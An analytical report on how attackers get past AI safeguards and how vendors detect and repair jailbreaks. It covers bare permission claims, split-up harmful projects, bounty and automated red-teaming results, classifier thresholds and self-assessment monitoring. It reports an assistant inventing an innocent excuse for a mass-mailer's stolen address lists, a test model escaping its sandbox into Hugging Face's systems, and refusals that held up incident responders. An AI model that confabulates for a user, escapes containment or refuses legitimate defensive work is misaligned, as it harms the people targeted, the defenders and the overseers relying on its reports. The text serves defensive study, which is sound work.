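Attackers often get help without using anything that looks like a jailbreak. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected prompt logs that attackers had accidentally exposed online. The logs came from computers running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Biasini reports in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026) that most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated disguises.

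A false claim of permission is one way to wrap a harmful request, but honest security testers write the same thing, so a classifier that flagged such claims would mostly flag the testers. A vendor also can't catch this wrapping before it spreads, because anyone can think of it without seeing it on a forum.

One user in the logs was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The AI assistant objected that the recipients had never signed up with the company named in the emails. When the user replied that they were former members, the assistant withdrew its objection and made up an innocent explanation for why the address lists carried the names of other businesses. Talos looked up the company and found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that it had copied its users' address books and sent invitations that seemed to come from friends. The assistant could not have learned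 about those complaints from the conversation, but it had seen the other businesses' names on the lists.

Models sometimes treated the same user very differently from one session to the next. A Portuguese-speaking tester asked one to run an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, against a live website. The model refused and asked for written authorisation, and it also declined to build a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, a short claim to own the site or server was enough for the model to begin attacking it.

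Talos could not always tell whether such people were working for a client or had invented one to persuade the model. This tester produced a report in the name of a security company and kept proper test records, but also attacked a server after acknowledging that it didn't belong to the target. A classifier has little chance of settling the question from a single message when investigators couldn't settle it from 64 sessions.

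Some users did provide better evidence of their intent. One had given the model the rules of a private bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. The rules listed the systems people could test, the methods the company excluded and the payment for each type of flaw. The model helped prepare more than 40 findings, and Talos considered the work legitimate. An attacker could invent a similar document, though, so a vendor would have to check it with the company before relying on it.

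Talos concludes that the models' safeguards gave little protection, but its cases are more mixed. In one, a Spanish-speaking attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade a model to look for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram. The model kept refusing, so the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. The refusals delayed the attack but did not prevent it, and they led the attacker to move the work where the first model's vendor could no longer observe it.

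The logs show that a bare claim can be enough to avoid a refusal. They can't show how often models refuse attackers in general, because they come only from people careless enough to expose them. In *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026), Biasini said he had hoped for more protection, but that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

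### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

An attacker can also split a project into requests that each look ordinary on their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several cases.

In one case, an Iranian operator used free accounts across 16 organisations to build malware and a phishing site aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards performed less consistently when the operator broke the work into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

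A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the group during internal investigations into suspected weapons development but does not explain what first drew its attention.

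Software can divide up an attack automatically. Biasini describes a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus that assigned each stage of an attack to a different AI agent. It had more than a dozen agents, none of which had the full objective. The operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted.

A vendor can sometimes recognise a suspicious combination of requests even when each request is ordinary. Suppose that in a given month 1 percent of web developers ask for a login page, 1 percent ask for a script that forwards form entries to a chat channel, and 1 percent ask for a page that appears only to visitors from one country. If these requests were independent, only one developer in a million would make all three. But related requests tend to go together, so the combination would be more common and less suspicious.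 The vendor also has to know that the same person made all three requests, which is difficult if that person has spread them across 16 organisations.

The operators in Anthropic's report often exposed themselves through evidence outside their prompts. A French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite political articles for about 70 fake news sites. Editors often ask for help rewriting articles, so the individual requests showed little about the agency's purpose. But on September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Investigators also found that all the sites shared infrastructure, which tied them to a single Claude account. A classifier that reads prompts could not detect these clues because they were on the public web.

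Three Iranian propaganda operations used virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but repeatedly told Claude their institutions, locations and roles. An operator in Bangladesh, who rotated through 29 accounts, put "fake news" in the name of the program that generated the stories.

Other operators left less evidence. Someone in Kenya asked Claude for political posts in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public. The same person also used the template to advertise shops. Anthropic began looking for the operation after OpenAI shared a tip about activity on OpenAI's service.

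These cases probably overstate how often operators slip up, because the report can include only operators Anthropic caught. The quality of an operator's work is not a reliable clue either. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed a year of Anthropic's investigations in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* and questioned the traditional assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques indicates how dangerous they are.

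Watching for patterns across sessions is also slower than blocking a request, because the operator already has many of the answers by the time a pattern appears. The advertising agency's network had published at least 8,913 articles, although few real people seem to have read them.

### Finding vulnerabilities

The hardest dual-use requests ask a model to find vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into software. A programmer who wants to fix a piece of code and a criminal who wants to break into it can paste in the same code and ask the same question. Both need a list of flaws, so checking the model's output doesn't distinguish them either.

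Anthropic tries to get around this by considering how much an answer adds to what attackers can already do. It wants Claude Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can also find, since attackers gain little from one more tool and defenders need to know what to fix. It wants to block what it calls high-uplift vulnerability finding, or finding flaws that other available models would miss. It also blocks the automatic writing of exploits. To support allowing the rest, Anthropic points out that security researchers and the US government have long held that disclosing flaws responsibly usually does more good than harm.

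This rule is sensible but hard for a classifier to apply. When someone submits code, neither the user nor the classifier can tell how hard its flaws are to find. A check on the answer has more information because it runs later, but it would have to estimate whether another model could have found the same flaw. The correct decision also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

Anthropic trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of request:

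| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
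| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, taking malicious software apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic distinguishes prohibited requests from high-risk ones by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. Defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as getting past antivirus software, but Anthropic thinks these help attackers far more. High-risk requests are part of a security professional's normal work, and Anthropic says that whether they are legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and who authorised it. Since Anthropic can't check this for most users, it blocks high-risk requests for everyone.

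### How a threshold creates a safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, so requests from neighbouring categories can receive similar scores. If a vendor set its threshold exactly where it wanted blocking to begin, many harmful requests would score just below it and get through. The vendor therefore sets the threshold lower and accepts that this will also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin.

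Suppose a vendor receives 100,000 cybersecurity requests and tries two thresholds. The numbers are invented, but they show how the trade-off works.

| Category | Requests | Blocked at a threshold of 0.8 | Blocked at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign use | 90,000 | 90 | 900 |
| Low-risk dual use | 8,000 | 800 | 4,000 |
| High-risk dual use | 1,900 | 1,520 | 1,843 |
| Prohibited use | 100 | 95 | 99 |

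Lowering the threshold reduces the number of high-risk and prohibited requests that get through from 385 to 58. But the vendor also blocks 4,010 more requests from the two safer categories, or about 12 for each additional risky request it stops. Many of those risky requests come from professionals with permission, so the vendor turns away far more than 12 legitimate users for each attacker it stops.

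The margin also weakens jailbreaks. For example, if a jailbreak prompt lowers the score of any request by 0.2, a request for malicious software that would normally score 0.95 scores 0.75, which gets past the threshold of 0.8 but not the threshold of 0.5. A routine question about a known type of flaw drops from 0.6 to 0.4 and gets past both. With the lower threshold, the jailbreak therefore unblocks only the routine question, so the jailbreak is minor in Anthropic's terms.

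A stronger jailbreak would get past both thresholds, so a wide margin gives the vendor more time but does not guarantee safety. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any of its earlier models and accepted that this would frustrate users. In the month before launch, it also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

Some evidence suggests that the strict settings deter misuse. Only one case in Anthropic's threat report involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it concerned distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. The other cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. But Fable 5 was available for only part of the period the report covers, and attackers may have found the other models good enough. The report also excludes any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

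### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing.

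The Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on both models on June 12. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

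The government's alarm is understandable. The safeguards were the main barrier between Fable 5's users and the abilities of Mythos 5, and somebody had got past them within days of the release. The model had also gone beyond listing flaws and written code to exploit one, which Anthropic itself wants to prevent. Officials had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was, and waiting for a full investigation would have left the model online even if the jailbreak proved to be very serious.

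Anthropic responded that the technique had exposed nothing unique, and classed the jailbreak as minor for that reason. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

If those tests are right, the Amazon researchers' results gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. This is strong evidence about what the technique had unblocked so far, but weaker evidence about what somebody else might have achieved by developing it further, which a government could reasonably worry about. Anthropic was also assessing its own product while losing access to its customers.

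Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide on July 1.

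The new classifier produces more false positives on routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic itself lists as benign. Anthropic did not say how many more when it announced the classifier. The trade-off is questionable based only on the outputs in Amazon's report, because a determined attacker could get the same help from Haiku 4.5. It makes more sense as a precaution against stronger versions of the technique, and it probably also helped end the suspension.

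A vendor that can block one technique can't necessarily block them all. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The theorem by Ball and colleagues supports this, at least for fast filters that read only the prompt. But imperfect defences can still be strong. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI's failure to find a cheap universal jailbreak in July, after the model's return, supports that view.

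If some jailbreaks will always exist, a government that treats any jailbreak as grounds for suspension will have to suspend every model. Officials therefore need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from minor ones. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### What overblocking costs defenders

Security teams object that strict safeguards obstruct people trying to stop attacks. Bianco (2026) describes one such case in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco Talos. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model, whose safeguards had been removed for a test, broke out of the test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions,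 and the switch delayed its response.

Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do this because running open models is its business. Bianco argues that most organisations could not have switched so quickly, and that analysts who have to work by hand during an attack lose time they can't recover. Attackers don't have this problem because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse them or remove the safety training from one that does.

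Bianco also thinks the trade-off has become worse for defenders. Commercial models used to reason so much better than open ones that they were worth using despite their refusals. Open models have since closed most of that gap, while newer commercial models, such as Fable 5, have tighter safeguards. He recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep another model ready. In his follow-up, *Sorry, I can’t help with that* (2026), he argues that organisations should be able to customise the safeguards on the AI they use.

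The Hugging Face incident shows that a refusal can slow defenders down at a bad moment. A single case can't show how often this happens, and Bianco doesn't say how long the delay lasted. As written, Anthropic's categories would allow much of the work he is worried about, because they list responding to security incidents, analysing logs and taking malicious software apart as benign. But a large safety margin can block benign requests too, including those from an analyst in the middle of an attack.

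On August 4, Talos published Biasini's complaint that models accept anyone's claim to have permission, and on August 25 it published Bianco's complaint that they refuse real defenders. Both can be correct, because a model that can't check a user's claim will sometimes help an attacker and sometimes refuse a defender. Making the model more or less strict reduces one of these mistakes but increases the other.

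Letting each organisation set its own safeguards would help the defenders, but the mass-mailer and the Portuguese-speaking tester would also have chosen permissive settings, so the vendor would still need to know which organisations to trust.

### Looser classifiers for biology

Anthropic was even stricter about biology at first. It deliberately launched Fable 5 so that almost every biology question triggered a fallback, its term for the switch to a less capable model. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it developed a more precise classifier. Its assessments had found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help unavailable elsewhere.

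Beneficial and harmful biology can involve the same work. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

A request can also look like routine scientific paperwork. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. In this case, the subject of the research alone justified caution, whatever the applicant intended.

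On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a more precise classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment on the new rules, and then retrained the classifier.

In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. Fable 5 can help users understand symptoms, interpret lab results and study biology, and healthcare professionals can use it for more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

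Unlike raising the threshold, retraining can reduce fallbacks without letting more harmful requests through, if the new classifier is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it did not publish detection rates for either version. The 85 percent figure is therefore a good measure of the benefit to users, but the effect on safety is much less certain.

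The reduction was possible because many of the blocked questions, such as a patient asking about a blood test, were easy to recognise as harmless once Anthropic had described them properly. A virologist and a weapons developer might word the questions that remain blocked in the same way, so better training data will help much less with those.

### Verified access for trusted users

A vendor can also check who its users are and give trusted ones a model with fewer restrictions. In the earlier example, 1,000 people asked for weaknesses in a website. If the vendor verifies 800 of the 990 legitimate users, mistakenly verifies one of the 10 attackers, and blocks everyone else, it helps 800 legitimate users and one attacker. A classifier could not do this at any threshold, because all 1,000 requests were identical.

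Anthropic already offers access of this kind in two fields. The Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity work, with fewer safeguards than the public has on Fable 5. In biology, its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic expects to keep its blocks on high-risk cybersecurity requests only until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

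In the example, 190 legitimate users still get nothing. They are likely to include students, independent researchers and small companies, who have less paperwork to prove what they do. Verification takes time, which is a problem for an organisation that applies only after somebody has broken into its systems. It also requires the vendor to collect more information about users, which creates privacy problems.

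Attackers can steal the access that a vendor gives to someone else. Cisco told Axios that some attackers in its study appeared to be using companies' compromised AI accounts. Anthropic's threat report describes criminals who steal customers' API keys to resell them, to get free computing, and to make the vendor attribute their attacks to the keys' owners. The key of a verified customer, such as a customer Anthropic has exempted from its classifiers, would be especially valuable.

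Some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI companies' suppliers, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. A Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model. All of the routes failed, but the group stole several vendors' API keys from one of the companies.

Even a correctly verified user may misuse their access. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report, who had stolen data from thousands of organisations through a software supplier, claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he was extorting. If so, he could have shown a vendor a genuine record of authorised security work, and the vendor would still have needed to monitor how he used the model.

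## Finding jailbreaks before attackers share them

A vendor that waits for a jailbreak to appear in its traffic or on a forum starts every repair after somebody else has the prompt. It can also attack its own safeguards, or pay others to do so, and close the gaps this reveals. This keeps jailbreaks from spreading only if defenders search at least as well as attackers and find the same weaknesses, because closing a gap that no attacker would have found protects nobody. Each repair must also stop variants of the attack without blocking so many harmless requests that the vendor has to undo it. The evidence that defenders can search well is now strong, but the evidence for the other conditions is mixed.

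### Bug bounties

In May 2025, Anthropic was offering between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of the classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The payment rose with the quality of the answers and the range of questions the jailbreak worked on. Anthropic calculated that if a skilled person needs about 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak, the top payment comes to $520 an hour.

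Only people who succeed earn the full prize. In Anthropic's earlier public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight chemical weapons questions, but only four did so on all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none needed fewer than 33. For someone with the same 4-in-339 odds, a $26,000 prize is worth about $300 on average. Experts have better odds, and the bounty pays smaller amounts for weaker jailbreaks. Still, most people would earn little, so the number who take part is a poor guide to how many would try if they had a stronger motive.

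A bounty also lets a vendor test its monitoring, because the vendor knows that the participants are attacking and which of them succeeded. Anthropic planned to run its offline monitoring on the bounty traffic to measure how many of the successful attackers it detected.

People now find far fewer jailbreaks per hour than they used to. 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's tests, describes a bounty for jailbreaking the company's biology classifiers. Participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight test questions and weaker ones for three others. In a cybersecurity test, two teams of outside experts spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

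These results suggest that the safeguards have improved, but the searches were small. A team of 50 people working full time would complete 430 hours of work in just over a day. A government that wanted a jailbreak could easily afford such a team, so a bounty that turns up few or no jailbreaks is only weak evidence that a well-funded attacker would fail.

OpenAI has run similar bounties. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. In October 2025 Google started a reward programme for flaws in its AI products, but the programme excludes jailbreaks, which Google asks users to report through the products instead. Paid testers would probably have quickly found a universal jailbreak as cheap as the one FAR.AI found for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

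Outside companies organise much larger searches. Gray Swan AI runs a contest platform on which more than 15,000 people have attacked AI systems for prize money, according to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast interview with Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson. He also said that some jailbreaks found on small open models then worked on leading commercial ones. Gasmi and colleagues found much less transfer, but where jailbreaks do transfer, attackers can search for them privately on open models, so a vendor can't tell how many hours of searching it has to match.

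### Government testers

Government testers have an advantage over most attackers because vendors help them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic gave them prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of the model without safeguards, and internal documents listing known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the arrangement and what the testers found.

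The testers could also see the classifiers' scores. Suppose a classifier blocks everything that scores above 0.8. An attacker who lowers a prompt's score from 0.99 to 0.85 sees only another refusal and may give up on a promising idea. A tester can see that the change helped and build on it.

With this access, the testers found that certain false annotations in a prompt made an early classifier miss an attack entirely. They also found attacks that disguised harmful text by encoding it or scattering it in harmless-looking pieces through a longer passage. The institutes also built software that improves a weak jailbreak step by step, and it produced an effective universal jailbreak.

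Anthropic patched the false-annotation weakness. For one of the encoding attacks, it restructured the whole safeguard system instead, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. It's hard to say how many of these weaknesses an attacker without scores or documents would have found. The testers were well-equipped experts who started before release, but they found some of the weaknesses only afterward.

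### Anthropic's automated red-teaming

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It expected the method to rely heavily on automation. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 1, 2027, but reached the goal on October 6.

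The system, called Anvil, runs many copies of Claude in parallel. Each copy sends a request to the protected model, reads the response and adjusts its next request. Researchers can suggest starting strategies. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil as a tool for both finding jailbreaks and designing better safeguards.

Anthropic compared Anvil with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026. It paired eight questions from the bounties with three generations of production classifiers, and for each of the 24 combinations it compared the severity of Anvil's best jailbreak with that of the best one from the bounties. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that Anvil's was more severe in 23 combinations and equally severe in the other. Anvil took 24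 to 48 hours, while the bounties were open for weeks or months.

Anthropic later published two further comparisons with outside experts.

| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: most severe jailbreak in 24 combinations | Ahead in none | Ahead in 23, level in 1 |
| Cybersecurity: 24 combinations of task and model | 11 successes reported in 22 attempted | 24 successes |
| Hidden reasoning: requests before the first substantial leak | About 102,200 | 435 |

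The biology result is impressive, but human participants in the 430-hour bounty apparently found no jailbreaks for half of the questions, so any jailbreak would have beaten them on those.

In the cybersecurity test, Anthropic counted a success only if the protected model carried out every step of the attack. The experts met this condition in two of their 11 reported successes. In the other nine, they used a second model with weak or no safeguards to write or run some of the code. Excluding those nine is reasonable when testing one model's safeguards, but they are still relevant to the risk of actual attacks because real attackers can combine models too.

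The third test concerned the text in which Claude works through a problem before answering. Anthropic hides this reasoning, and some people try to extract it to train other models. Anvil got its first substantial leak with 1/235 as many requests as the experts, but a first success depends partly on luck. Its success on at least 38 of 76 tasks within about 102,200 requests is a better sign of its efficiency. Anvil's worst leaks were about as severe as the experts' worst, according to 凤凰网.

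Unlike an attacker, Anvil has tools for probing the classifiers' scores, runs no risk of having its account suspended, and uses a version of Claude without the usual safeguards. When Anthropic switched those safeguards on for Anvil's model, they blocked 97 percent of the sessions, 85 percent of them at the first request. An attacker therefore can't easily build a copy of Anvil on Claude, and would have to use an open model or one with weaker safeguards. Anvil succeeds more often when it runs on a more capable model, so the vendor keeps its advantage as long as its own model is better than the attacker's.

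Safeguards obstruct outside researchers as well as attackers. Skye and Eam had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol try to restore the safety of an open model whose refusals had been removed. They excluded biological and medical questions to avoid triggering safeguards. Outside researchers may therefore have the most trouble studying the fields where a jailbreak would do the most harm.

Anvil's results also reflect badly on the safeguards, which it bypassed in every combination of the cybersecurity test in half an hour to three and a half hours. Still, most tasks took it 1,000 to 10,000 messages with the safeguards on, compared with 100 to 1,000 with them off.

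### Whether defenders find the same weaknesses

Anvil could find more severe jailbreaks than people do and still miss the ones that attackers will use. To compare Anvil's methods with people's, Anthropic sampled the attack records of both and had Claude describe the strategies and sort them into 54 groups. Thirty groups appeared in both sets of records, 18 only in the human records, and six only in Anvil's.

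Anvil found 30 of the 48 groups of strategies that people used, so a vendor that relied on it alone would have missed more than a third of them. The missed strategies tended to be weaker, with a median score of 0.38 compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil found, but an attacker needs only one that works.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many strategies both sides missed. People found 30 of Anvil's 36 groups, or 83 percent. If they found the same share of all existing groups, the 48 groups they found would imply a total of about 58 (48 divided by 0.83), and neither side would have found about four of them. The real number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that the two searches were independent. Both were likely to find the obvious strategies first, and Anvil's researchers could suggest methods that people already knew.

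Anvil is therefore a poor reason to end the bounties, because people tried a wider range of strategies. Anvil did have a higher average score on 21 of the 30 strategies that both used. Anthropic could also use the 18 strategies that only people found as starting points for Anvil's next search.

### Searching live traffic with self-assessment

Red-teaming covers only the attacks that somebody, or some program, thinks to try. To find what attackers actually do, a vendor has to search its own traffic. A separate model that rereads every conversation is expensive, so Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations instead. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Claude produces an assessment, and 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) describes what happens to it afterwards:

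1. A user sends a message, and Claude answers as usual.
2. The system adds a short instruction that asks Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence reason.
4. The system stores this assessment and keeps it out of the conversation, so the user never sees it and it doesn't affect later answers.
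5. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team.

Self-assessment takes little extra computing because the results of processing the conversation are still in memory, so Claude has to read only a short instruction and write a few words. It adds less than 2 percent to the computing needed for Claude's answers, compared with 23.7 percent for the first version of Constitutional Classifiers.

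On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, not the share of verified harm that self-assessment catches. If the stronger classifier flags only 80 percent of harmful conversations, self-assessment might catch as few as 62 percent of them (78 percent of 80 percent). The share could also exceed 78 percent if some of the conversations that only the stronger classifier flagged were harmless.

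Claude learned to write the assessments from examples by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it will probably miss any harmful content that model fails to detect. The method also depends heavily on the assessing model's capability. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16 percent of violations and the largest 96 percent, both at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

The researchers also left all examples of either cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data. Claude's detection rate in the omitted field barely fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80 percent. This is good evidence that self-assessment can detect unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. Detecting an unfamiliar way of disguising those requests is a different task, and jailbreaks are worth sharing because of how they disguise a request.

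At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a large vendor's staff can't read every flag. Grouping flags by customer helps when one organisation causes a lot of harm. A customer with 1,000 harmless conversations a day gets about 10 false flags. If 100 of those conversations were harmful, the customer would get about 87 flags (78 correct and nine false), which stands out clearly.

Two of Anthropic's discoveries were valuable but don't count as catching a jailbreak early. In one, self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and the company reported the violations to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In the other, in September, the company exposed a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

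Grouping flags by organisation works much less well when 20 people use a new prompt once each, because every account then has at most one correct flag among the day's false alarms. To connect the 20 uses, the vendor has to compare the text of the flagged prompts instead of counting flags per account. It could then use active monitoring to check whether the wrapping the prompts share works with other payloads.

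When Claude checks its own conversations for jailbreaks, a prompt that tricked it into answering may also trick it into labeling the conversation harmless. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a "circular dependency". A small separate classifier understands less of a long conversation, but the jailbreak hasn't already worked on it.

Self-assessment is partly protected against deception because the attacker doesn't write the final instruction, and by then Claude can see its own answer, which may be plainly harmful even if the prompt looked innocent. The 78 percent figure doesn't show whether this is enough, because it probably includes many conversations in which Claude refused and wasn't deceived. The rate for successful jailbreaks could be much lower.

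In a test against determined attackers, using self-assessment as a real-time filter reduced their success rate only from 79 to 54 percent, because they could learn from a refusal which wording to change. Anthropic therefore runs it after the model has answered, without alerting the user. This deprives attackers of feedback, but it also lets the first users of a jailbreak get what they asked for.

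O'Shei expects organisations to keep using self-assessment alongside independent checks, and the evidence supports this. A check that doesn't share Claude's mistakes is especially useful for conversations in which Claude complied. It would also help if a future model deliberately deceived its users, since that model could lie in its self-assessments too.

### How far a repair reaches

Once a vendor has an example of a new jailbreak, it needs a fix that also stops variants. Peng and colleagues tested ways to do this in *Rapid Response* (2024), before vendors commonly protected their models with today's kind of classifier. They took a few examples of an attack strategy, had a language model write many similar attacks, and used the enlarged collection to update a defence. Their best method retrained a classifier that reads the user's prompt.

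After seeing one example of each strategy, this classifier reduced the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants that differed more from the examples by a factor of more than 15. An attack that had worked 60 percent of the time would then work at most 0.25 percent of the time if it closely resembled an example, and at most 4 percent if it differed more. A 0.25 percent success rate nearly eliminates the attack, but at 4 percent a patient attacker would still get a usable jailbreak after about 25 attempts on average.

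Vendors now plan for fast repairs. Anthropic says it can often fix a vulnerability within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but may need weeks or months if an attack reveals a fundamental flaw. It chooses between these responses based on how widely known and effective the jailbreak is, and on the repair's cost and effect on legitimate users. The repair to Fable 5 took about two and a half weeks, but the negotiations with the US government make that a poor measure of how fast the technical work can be done.

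Anthropic's newer tests show how much the attacker affects how well a fix seems to work. 凤凰网 reported that the company updated the classifiers that protect Claude's hidden reasoning, then measured the effect in several ways.

| Test | Before the updates | After the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known attacks: share missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Anvil on Opus 5.5: requests until half of the sessions succeeded | 2,631 | 9,003 |
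| Anvil on Fable 5.1: requests until half of the sessions succeeded | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Live traffic on Opus 5: share of extraction attempts that succeeded | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Live traffic on Fable 5.1: share of extraction attempts that succeeded | 33.8% | 0% |

The updates made the classifiers almost 80 times better against the known attacks, but an attacker that adapts needed only three to three and a half times as many requests as before. The second result is a much better guide to how long a repair will last, because people who share jailbreaks also change them when they stop working. The improvement in live traffic is encouraging, but Anthropic made other changes during the same period and doesn't attribute all of the improvement to Anvil.

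A full evaluation with Anvil used to take about a day. Anthropic shortened this to three hours by reusing 79 combinations of a task and an attack strategy that had worked before. The shorter test still ranked the classifiers in the same order, so engineers can compare several versions of a fix in one day. Because the shorter test starts from known strategies, they still need to run the full search from time to time.

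All five measurements in the table concern attacks, so a classifier that blocked every request would score perfectly on all of them. A vendor therefore also has to test a repair on harmless requests, because it can add false positives, as the Fable 5 repair did.

Frequent repairs can add up to many false positives, even if each repair adds few. Suppose each one raises the false-positive rate by 0.01 percentage points, and the vendor with 100 million conversations a day makes one repair a week. After a year, it would block about 520,000 more harmless conversations every day. A vendor can avoid some of these false positives by retraining the whole classifier with better examples of harmless requests, as Anthropic did for biology, but that takes longer than a quick patch. A vendor whose automated system reports dozens of jailbreaks therefore has to decide which ones are worth repairing immediately.

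### Ranking jailbreaks by severity

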